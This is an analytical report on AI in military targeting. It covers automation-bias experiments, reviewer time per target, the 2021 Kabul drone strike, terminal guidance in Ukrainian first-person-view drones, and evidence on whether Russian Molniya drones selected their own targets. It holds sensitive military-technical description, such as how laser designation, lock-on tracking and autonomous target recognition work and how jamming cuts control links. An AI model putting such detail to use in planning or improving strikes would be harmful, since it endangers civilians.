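Three facts matter in almost any strike, and the person who approves it seldom establishes any of them personally.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What is the target? | Video, intercepted calls, informants, software labels | Reports about one person become attached to another |
| Where is it? | A calculation from the aircraft's position and the camera's angle | The camera's angle is slightly off, or the tracker has switched to another car |
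| Which civilians are nearby? | Recent video, databases, a specialist's estimate | People are indoors or hidden, or the database is out of date |

If each of the three answers is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right in about 86% of cases (0.95³). A commander who weighed every case perfectly would still base about one decision in seven on at least one wrong answer.

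The commander can still refuse, wait or ask for another look, and a reckless commander will do more harm than a careful one with the same information. But if the database lists a school as a military building, even a careful commander will start from a wrong estimate of the expected civilian harm.

People depended on other people's accounts long before AI, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that any piece of information can influence a decision. The practical difference is that a commander can question an analyst more easily than an AI system. The analyst can explain why he thinks a car belongs to an armed group, while the system may show only a labeled box on a screen.

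### Do people accept a machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can make people act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, makes people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

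Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. This understates the advice's influence, because random advice agrees with about half of all first answers and gives no reason to change those. If nearly all the changes followed a disagreement, participants changed their answers in about 46% of disagreements.

People who knew a little about AI were the most willing to follow it. The probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. When participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, they followed the human analyst more often than the AI.

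In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could find the right answer by checking the picture against a guide. When the AI was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. These figures are adjusted for differences such as sex, age and practice scores.

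The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it because the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They were also much better at the task from the start, with 77% of their practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the public, about what guessing would produce.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrusted the AI more than they overtrusted it. That conclusion looks shaky, because many of these "rejections" may be rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and there was nothing to change. The researchers count people as following advice only if they changed their answer. They describe the analysis as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it includes 1,592 rounds for the public,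 close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560).

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference in two simulated drone strike experiments, with 135 and 423 people. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

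When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They were somewhat less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military procedure. Their participants also had little except a fading memory to check the robot against, while the cadets had a picture and a guide, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Expertise seems to matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, and all four had experts do tasks from their own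 field.

The experiment closest to real targeting found the opposite bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

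This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because someone can approve fewer of a machine's proposals and still miss the bad ones. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching, and they don't have a commander waiting for the next hundred targets.

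Real work differs from these tests in other ways that could make automation bias worse. In the aircraft and robot tasks, participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box along with the video and may never form a separate opinion. Very accurate software can also make people less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

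None of the aircraft experiments measured errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. These errors may matter more in targeting than accepting a wrong answer from the software. Staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab school strike. If that account is right, they made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning to mean the intelligence was current.

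Advice may also affect how people value lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then chose how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. No group answered a second time without advice, so some of these cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if the effect is real, a system that always frames a strike in terms of soldiers saved could influence how a commander weighs those lives, the one judgement that seems to be entirely the commander's.

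### How long does a review take?

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices in enough time to affect the outcome. The pace of the war with Iran raises the question of whether reviewers had enough time. The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds isn't the time anyone had to review a target, because many people can work at once. The average is:

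review time = (reviewers × hours worked) ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

The number of reviewers isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate how much time each target actually received. For illustration, 20 people, the size of the team in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, working 12 hours each would have about 14 minutes for each of the first day's 1,000 targets. If three people had to examine every target, each reviewer would have less than five minutes per target. With 200 people and the same three-person requirement, each would have 48 minutes.

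Fixed sites that were on a target list before the war might need only a quick check for changes, but the site in Minab had changed.

Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command wrote in March 2026 that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds", and that humans will always make the final decisions (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Faster sorting could leave people more time for judgement. In a perfect world, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, it would let them concentrate on choices such as whether an attack is lawful. The result depends on whether commanders use the time saved to look longer at each target or to attack more targets.

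Shereshevsky expects AI targeting software to lead to more attacks. In his illustration, a human-led process finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. With the same number of reviewers, each target would get less than a hundredth of the attention. His deeper worry is that destruction could increase without any individual decision becoming unlawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to hit them all. Software could remove that limit. One remedy he discusses is to presume that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He presents this as theory, and it is unclear whether armies in a bitter war would show more restraint without the software.

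In the best-known claim about review time, an Israeli intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target. At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The Israeli army replied that analysts examine each target independently, but that doesn't establish how much time the officers spent, since an independent examination can be long or short.

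Kahn and colleagues think reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post article, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. But commanders could have set a low standard and officers could also have worked quickly. The officer's statement is direct evidence of how he worked, but not of how the whole army did.

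### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

In Kabul, US forces watched a white Corolla for eight hours and still made the wrong decision, killing ten civilians. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. The youngest victim was two years old, according to a list published by CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war.

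Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who led the inquiry, blamed "execution errors," confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The full report is classified.

Confirmation bias can make watchers' judgment less accurate the longer they watch. Suppose they start by thinking there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a driver is a bomber. They then see six ambiguous events, such as somebody loading a heavy bag, each equally likely whether he is a bomber or an aid worker. These events should leave the odds unchanged. But if the watchers treat each one as twice as likely for a bomber, they double the odds six times, to 64 to 9, or a chance of about 88%.

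In Thompson's article, an Air Force major says persistence is an advantage of the Predator and Reaper, because crews can watch a target long enough to ensure it is hostile. Watching longer prevents mistakes only if the crews look for signs that they are wrong. The chain of approval has the same weakness, because a lawyer and a general who receive the same mistaken identification can both do their jobs properly and still approve the strike.

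The inquiry also found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch, according to Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. Said pointed out that he had weeks to review the data, while the strike team had only hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. So the team had too little time to find the crucial detail in so much data, though it had plenty of time to become convinced about the car.

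Said repeatedly advised against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which he called "very unique". He had a point, since the team was under unusually heavy pressure three days after an attack at Kabul airport had killed 13 Americans. But Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises questions about the drone programme's basic methods. The Intercept also criticised how thin the evidence for such strikes can be. Inferring a stranger's intentions from how he drives and loads his car is a problem in any strike of this kind.

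### Could automation have prevented it?

Software might have helped in Kabul. A program could have checked the Corolla's stops against known addresses and identified one as the office of an aid group. A detector could have searched the last minutes of video for people while the crew concentrated on the car. Growing attachment to a theory during the day would not have biased either program's results.

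A detector adds less if it misses the same things as human screeners. Suppose a screener misses half the children in the video and a detector misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 15% of the children. If the detector misses only children whom the screener also misses, both miss 30%. The people in the Kabul footage were partly hidden, so software would have had difficulty detecting them too. A detector sensitive enough to find them might also raise so many false alarms over a city that crews would stop paying attention.

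Software could also have made the error worse. A program trained to recognise suspicious behaviour might have scored the Corolla's route as typical of a bomber, much as SKYNET gave a journalist a high score for travelling like a courier. The score would then have looked to the strike cell like independent confirmation of its theory.

Using software to look for reasons not to strike is probably safer than using it to nominate targets. A false alarm then causes a delay or a missed target, whereas a wrong nomination can get people killed. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but that result may not carry over to a strike cell.

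Military history includes failures from trusting automation too much and from trusting it too little. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

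## What does the drone do after a person has chosen the target?

Once a person has chosen a target, software does most of the aiming. A Reaper's crew can usually still move the aim point while the missile is in the air. Small drones with terminal guidance (automatic steering in the last part of the flight) can complete an attack after the pilot has lost contact with them, at which point nobody can call it off.

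### Camera, laser and missile

A Reaper's sensor operator centres the camera on the target and switches on a tracker. The tracker stores a small patch of the picture, searches the next frame for the closest match, and turns the camera to keep the target in the centre. The satellite link is too slow for the operator to do this by hand. Its delay is nearly half a second, and a truck at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time, so the operator would tend to aim behind it.

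The laser points where the camera points. The U.S. Air Force lists it as a rangefinder and designator, which marks a target for laser-guided weapons. The missile's seeker detects the laser light reflected off the target, and the missile steers to keep that light in the centre of its view. The missile responds only to this light, so if the tracker slips from the truck to a bus, the missile follows the laser to the bus.

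After launch, the crew can still choose where the laser points, but they can't recall the missile or slow it down. If they switched off the laser, the missile would keep flying with nothing to steer towards and could come down somewhere nobody had checked.

Even a full crew with a working link cannot stop or redirect some other Reaper weapons after release. The GBU-38, also on the Air Force's list, is a bomb that steers to stored coordinates, so the laser has no effect on it. An object dropped from 6,000 metres takes about 35 seconds to fall, ignoring air resistance, and a person on foot can cover about 50 metres in that time. The bomb will fall on the chosen coordinates even if someone else has arrived there in the meantime.

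### How a small drone completes an attack

CSIS saw a demonstration of terminal guidance for first-person-view drones. The pilot found a moving truck in the video and flipped a switch, which put a red square around the truck and handed the flying to software. One algorithm followed the truck from frame to frame while another flew the drone towards it. Manufacturers described a different system as one of the most widely used. It lets the pilot still nudge the drone after locking on, for example towards a tank's thinner armour. If the link to the pilot fails, the pilot can no longer do this and the drone carries on by itself.

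This kind of software follows whatever the pilot marked and doesn't have to recognise it as, say, a truck, so its job is easier than detecting trucks in hours of surveillance video. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance and target locking among the specific, predictable tasks that machine learning can perform without much processing power, but adds that some of these tasks may need more advanced AI.

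A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database describes one such attack. Russian jammers had stopped earlier drones sent to attack a building in the village of Borysivka. A Ukrainian pilot called Lipa tried again with a Bumblebee, a drone from a company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. A colleague compared the camera image with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch, and the drone descended on its own. It lost its connection on the way down but kept going and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the impact, but it was unclear whether the explosion had hurt any soldiers.

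The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that CSIS credits with up to 80% of successful Ukrainian attacks on Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route automatically, but operators mostly handled the final approach themselves. They prepared with a 15-to-20-page plan that described the mission minute by minute. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch from manual to automatic control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

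### Why pilots lose the link near the target

Both sides protect valuable equipment with jammers. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cross 300 metres, and the pilot can't steer it during that time if the link drops at the edge. A drone that locks on to its target before it reaches the jammed area no longer needs the link. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukraine's own jamming also frequently interferes with its drones.

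Terrain and trees also block radio signals. If a pilot's antenna is at ground level, a line of 20-metre-tall trees is 5 km away, and the target is 1 km beyond them, a straight line from the antenna over the treetops passes 24 metres above the target (20 × 6/5). A drone diving at the target drops below that line and can lose contact with the pilot even if there is no jammer nearby.

Even when the link is working, the pilot sees the drone's video late. CSIS gives delays of two to three seconds, which seems long for a simple radio link, but half a second would be enough to cause trouble, because a vehicle moving at 40 km/h travels more than 5 metres in that time. Software on the drone avoids this delay because it reacts to the vehicle's movement without sending anything to the pilot.

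In the most effective guided drones, software flies only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, where jamming and pilot error cause the most failures, according to DroneXL (2026). Resilience Media reports that about nine in ten hand-flown first-person-view drones fail under heavy jamming.

### Do guided drones hit more often?

They probably do, but nobody has published a controlled comparison from the battlefield. The best-known estimate comes from CSIS, whose interviewees included people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies. Jajcay, a drone operator, kept his own count of hand-flown missions and published it in War on the Rocks. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, September 2026) describes the only test with published rules.

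| Type of flight | Hit rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, all pilots | 10–20% | Estimate that CSIS interviewees agreed on |
| By hand, highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Frontline operators' estimate, given to CSIS |
| By hand, Jajcay's missions | 43% of flights, or 20–30% of requested missions | His own combat count in War on the Rocks |
| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | Estimate that CSIS interviewees agreed on |
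| Automatic attack on a test range | At least two hits in three attempts for six of seven manufacturers | Test by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine |

CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its percentages imply an increase of between 3.5 times (a success rate rising from 20% to 70%) and 8 times (from 10% to 80%). For highly skilled pilots, the increase is only 1.4 to 2.7 times, so guidance helps beginners most. CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn to use automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

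The hit rate also depends on which flights it includes. If 40% of drones crash or get shot down before they are close enough to lock on, and 75% of the rest hit, the rate is 75% after lock-on but 45% for all launches. Similarly, Jajcay's lower figure includes missions that his team declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming. Terminal guidance might let a team fly some of those missions and so get more hits, even if the hit rate per flight stayed the same.

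The estimate that hand-flown drones typically hit 10 to 20% of the time may also be out of date. Ukrainian forces carried out 200,218 successful strikes in June 2026, according to defence ministry figures in The Kyiv Independent (2026). At a 15% hit rate, that would have taken about 1.3 million drones, roughly twice what Ukraine's industry says it can produce in a month. Some of the strikes probably came from reusable drones that drop several bombs, and the ministry may count hits generously, but the total is still hard to reconcile with such a low hit rate.

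In the ministry's test, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed. A drone with a true hit rate of 20% would pass only about one time in ten, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for that result. But a drone with a hit rate of 50% would pass half the time, and one with a hit rate of 80% would pass about nine times in ten. The test is therefore good evidence that the guidance works, but it can't measure the hit rate precisely. The ministry does not mention any jamming during the test or any comparison with drones flown by hand.

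A hit doesn't necessarily destroy the target. The operators CSIS interviewed expect a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point. That is usually close enough to hit a tank, but not always close enough to hit the part where an explosion would do the most damage.

### How common are these drones?

Terminal guidance has spread quickly, but most drones still seem to fly without it. McAuliffe wrote in Salon in September 2026 that there was no reliable estimate, but that reports suggested drones with such functions were a small percentage of the millions both sides had used.

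The earlier figures are consistent with what she says. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of a total of nearly 2 million drones. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that by 2025 Ukraine was using an average of more than 200,000 first-person-view drones a month.

The numbers have grown since then. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), and the armed forces use more than 70 different AI and computer-vision systems to strike targets. These figures don't show how many drones carry the software, but there is a better figure for one weapon, the Hornet loitering munition. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes an unnamed defence source who said Ukraine had used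 more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance. That is about 3,300 a month, a small number compared with 200,000 first-person-view drones.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the beginning of 2026 and September, but it doesn't give a starting number. All successful drone strikes nearly doubled between January and June. If the total then stayed at June's level, the share of successful strikes that used AI guidance grew about fivefold. A starting share of 1% would have grown to about 5%, and a starting share of 5% to about 26%.

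Trench Art, a newsletter, describes the "widespread adoption" of terminal guidance. This doesn't necessarily contradict McAuliffe, because guided drones can make up a much larger share of hits than of launches. If 5% of the drones launched had guidance and hit 75% of the time, while the rest hit 15% of the time, the guided ones would account for about 21% of all hits. Many units may also have a few guided drones and save them for targets protected by jammers.

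### What can go wrong after the lock

A drone's lock can slip from one truck to a similar one nearby, and the same error happens when software tracks vehicles in surveillance video. An analyst can correct the error in the video. A first-person-view pilot can also correct it if the link to the drone still works, but without the link the drone attacks the wrong truck.

The drone can also lose sight of a vehicle that drives under trees. At 40 km/h, the vehicle travels about 55 metres in five seconds, and it may not come out again. The software can steer for the place where it last saw the vehicle, or it can search for the vehicle again. UNN describes drones that automatically find their target again after an interruption. This helps if the right vehicle reappears, but if the software picks up a different one that comes out first, it has in effect chosen a new target. CSIS says the technology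 still has trouble with some targets, including fast-moving and camouflaged ones.

A pilot who flies by hand to the end may also notice a mistake that wasn't visible at the start. An inflatable decoy can pass for a tank from 500 metres and look obviously fake from 50. A drone that is only following the marked shape will fly into it. Hitting a decoy wastes one drone, but the same mistake can happen with a civilian truck that looked military from a distance. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a "probable" Russian tank in November 2025 after its communications link was disrupted. The operator had selected the target, but it was still uncertain what the target was.

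Civilians may arrive after the drone has lost its link to the operator. At 100 km/h, a drone that locks on from a kilometre away flies for 36 seconds before it hits. In that time a car at 50 km/h can travel 500 metres, and someone on foot can walk about 50 metres. The tracker follows the marked vehicle, not the street around it. CSIS describes one system that can recognise civilian cars, but software that can do this doesn't necessarily break off an attack when one appears. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that AI compares camera images with stored examples and does not "understand" a situation as an operator does.

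The software may also choose where on a target to strike. According to McAuliffe, Russian operators selected a gas station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area in July 2026, and software on the drone picked the exact aim point. The attack killed three civilians. Better tracking would not have removed the danger to people there, because the operators had chosen to attack a gas station.

### Does a person who can't abort control the strike?

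The pilot arguably still controls the attack during terminal guidance, having looked at a particular object, decided to attack it, and accepted the risk of what might happen in the next few seconds. Crews can't recall an artillery shell or a GBU-38 bomb dropped from a Reaper, yet few people would say that nobody controls these weapons. Terminal guidance may increase the pilot's control, because a jammed drone without it can crash into whatever is below. Because a person selects the target, these drones fall outside the US definition of an autonomous weapon system.

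The opposite view is that controlling a strike includes being able to respond when the facts change. Liu and Xu's definition of meaningful human control requires informed choices in enough time to affect the outcome, and a pilot with no link to the drone can't affect it. The comparison with a shell is also imperfect, because a shell can miss but can't switch to another vehicle. A drone can, since its path depends on pictures that the pilot never sees.

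CSIS writes that operators can override automatic functions under current Ukrainian practice. It also explains that a drone can lock on from outside the jammed area and continue "without a human in the loop". Both statements are accurate, but for different parts of the flight, because operators can override the drone only while the link works.

Ukraine and Russia also describe human control differently. According to McAuliffe, Ukrainian rules require a person to verify the target in the "final stages of interception". Russian officials emphasise the ability to change or deactivate the system and to limit what it can attack, but not verification of each target. A drone that loses its link after a pilot has checked and marked a tank would probably satisfy the Ukrainian rule, depending on how early a "final stage" can begin, but it would fail a test that required someone to be able to deactivate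 it. A drone that finds its own target but keeps a working link would pass that test and fail the Ukrainian rule.

The disagreement is about whether control has to last until impact. A single answer for all terminal guidance seems wrong, because the time to impact and the surroundings vary so much. If a pilot locks on to a tank in an empty field from 150 metres away, the drone hits about five seconds later. Very little can change in that time, so it seems fair to treat the drone like a shell. If the pilot locks on to a car in a town from a kilometre away, people can walk into the street during the 36 seconds before impact, and the buildings make the pilot more likely to lose the link.

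## Have armed drones already chosen their own targets?

Armed drones have probably chosen their own targets, but nobody has published proof for a particular strike. When a pilot marks a truck and software steers the drone into it, the pilot has chosen the target. Russia and Ukraine have both reportedly let software choose the target instead. The best-documented of these reported attacks, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killed three civilians. There is fairly good evidence of how that type of drone works, but much less of what its software did that day.

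### What would prove it?

For a drone to have chosen its own target, three things must be true of the same attack. Before launch, people set only an area to search or a class of object to look for, such as fuel tanks. The drone's software then picked the particular object to attack, and nobody approved that choice before the weapon struck.

Armed drones that choose their own targets are an old idea. The Harpy was designed to dive at whichever radar of the right type it detects. Newer drones choose targets with a camera and a cheap computer, and they look for ordinary objects that civilians also own and stand next to.

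People can leave the software a little choice or a lot. If they send a drone to a particular fuel depot, programmed to hit a tank, the software chooses only which tank. If they send it along a road, programmed to hit the first truck it finds, the software chooses which truck to hit and therefore which driver dies. Both attacks pass the test, but the second leaves far more of the choice to the software.

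Many claims of autonomy are based on wrecks with no control antenna. A missing antenna rules out a pilot steering by radio, but it doesn't distinguish a drone that picks its own target from one that flies a fixed route without a pilot, as a basic Shahed does. A pilot could also have steered the drone through a fibre-optic cable, though investigators would probably find the cable or its reel.

A log from the drone's computer would be much better evidence if it listed the objects the software detected and the one it steered towards. If workers moved a fuel tank 50 metres after the operators had planned the attack, and the drone hit the tank in its new position, that could also help, because the drone couldn't have been flying to stored coordinates. But a person might still have picked that tank from a photograph and told the software to look for it.

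### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The drone was a Molniya, a small Russian type that looks like a model aeroplane. Before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who was advising Ukraine's defence ministry, had reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility. That drone carried only a camera and a computer. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* treats this as a sign of greater autonomy, though Beskrestnov at that stage called full autonomy only a possibility. By 3 July he was saying that Russia had begun using an autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

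Three days later, about six Molniyas flew towards the city together. Kramer (2026) reports in The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had programmed one of them to fly to a particular gas station. It hit a wall on the way in and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, as she ran away. The Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET reports in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* that Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their wounds.

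Ukrainian officials and drone experts think the weapon works like this:

1. Operators load pictures of the terrain and send the drone towards a site, such as a gas station.
2. On the way, the software compares the camera's view with those pictures to stay on course.
3. Near the site, it searches the view for objects that its developers trained it to recognise, such as propane tanks.
4. It picks one and steers into it.

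If this account is right, people chose the gas station and the kind of object to hit, and let the drone choose the exact object. Some findings support it more strongly than others.

| What Ukrainian investigators reported | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals from the group | A pilot steering by radio | A fixed route, or software choosing the target |
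| A camera and a small Nvidia computer | A flight on stored coordinates alone | A camera that only helps with navigation |
| Stored pictures of the terrain | Dependence on satellite navigation | A fixed end point that the drone reaches by landmarks |
| Code showing which objects to recognise and attack | A fixed end point with no recognition | Whether a person had already picked one tank |

The code is the most important of these findings and the one outsiders know least about. A list of object types shows what a program can recognise, but another part of the software controls what the drone does next. After recognising a tank, the drone might dive at the nearest match, or it might only correct its aim at a point somebody had set. The officials say the code also showed what the drone was to attack, which favours their account, but neither they nor Kramer appears to have published it for others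 to check.

It is also unclear which drone the code came from. Kramer attributes the unencrypted computer to "the Zaporizhzhia attack", but the drone that killed the three people exploded. Officials showed his newspaper the debris of two others that had not detonated, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs of those two that the computer was its Jetson Orin. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the article. The code seems more likely to have come from an intact drone, though a computer might still be readable after an explosion. If it did come from an intact drone, the evidence about the fatal one is that it was the same type and flew without radio like the others in its group. Inferring that it ran the same code is reasonable, but reading its own memory would be stronger evidence.

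Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia module "is the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code running on it would be better proof, since the same computer could compare terrain pictures or keep a lock on a target that a pilot had marked. The module has also turned up in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

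### Did the software choose anything that day?

The drone may not have chosen a target. Kramer's sources infer from its training that it was "most likely" after propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building near the gas station and never reached them. Nobody has described a record of it detecting a tank before it hit the wall. The three deaths therefore came from a navigation failure, or at least a failure to avoid an obstacle, and neither a person nor a program had picked those three people.

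Accounts of the strike differ in how much they claim. Bondar told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone "outfitted with such a system". That would be true even if the system had not yet picked a target. In an opinion article, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) goes further and says that the drone determined targets on its own. He also says it had no connection to its "original operator", which could suggest that the drone had escaped someone's control, but no one has shown that it ever had a link to an operator.

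The people who launched the drone also decided what to aim it at, which was the decision that mattered most for civilians. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at gas-station pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

Some experts object to the phrase "fully autonomous". Vadym Kushnikov, of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool". Bondar has written that this kind of technology does not make a weapon fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. An expert told UNN that it was still too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, because an operator has to guide the system to the right area before the drone starts searching. But a drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds would pass the test. These experts disagree with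 the headlines mostly about what "fully" means, and none of them denies that the software can pick an object.

No later finding appears to have overturned or independently confirmed the Ukrainian account. More evidence may be hard to get. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that a Molniya shot down over the Zaporizhzhia area had a separate circuit to blow it up if somebody opened the top cover. It seems odd to booby-trap a drone and leave its computer unencrypted. Perhaps the developers were in a hurry, which would fit with Ukraine's claim that Russia had been testing these drones only since May.

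### The V2U and the first warehouse

The V2U is another Russian attack drone. Beskrestnov told the Ukrainian radio station NV that he had seen it before the new Molniya, and that Russia had put some elements of AI into the Lancet, a loitering munition, before either of them (NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026)). In September he said Russian forces had used AI-driven V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026).

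"AI-driven" could mean that the operators had chosen a particular gas station, any gas station in a district, or a point on a map that the drone found by its landmarks. Beskrestnov said that an operator can show such a drone what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it sees. An attack on that order would clearly pass the test, but he gave it as an example and did not say that anybody had flown such a mission with a V2U.

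The order is also dangerous. Suppose a drone passes 50 other buildings before it reaches a warehouse, and its software mistakes each of them for a warehouse 1% of the time. It would get past all 50 with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so it would attack the wrong building almost four times in ten. Each false alert leads to an attack because no analyst can dismiss it first, as one using Maven can. Rob Lee, of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, wrote in December that Russia's automatic target recognition often produces many false positives and that nobody should use it without human involvement, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. Sending the drone to one gas station reduces this risk, because it passes fewer things it could mistake for its target while searching.

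Other Russian weapons have parts that would let them recognise objects. United24 Media's *New Russian attack drone hunts targets without GPS or human control* describes an unnamed loitering munition with a 14-megapixel camera, a Jetson computer and a laser rangefinder. The parts alone are not proof of what its operators set it to do.

### Ukraine's own tests

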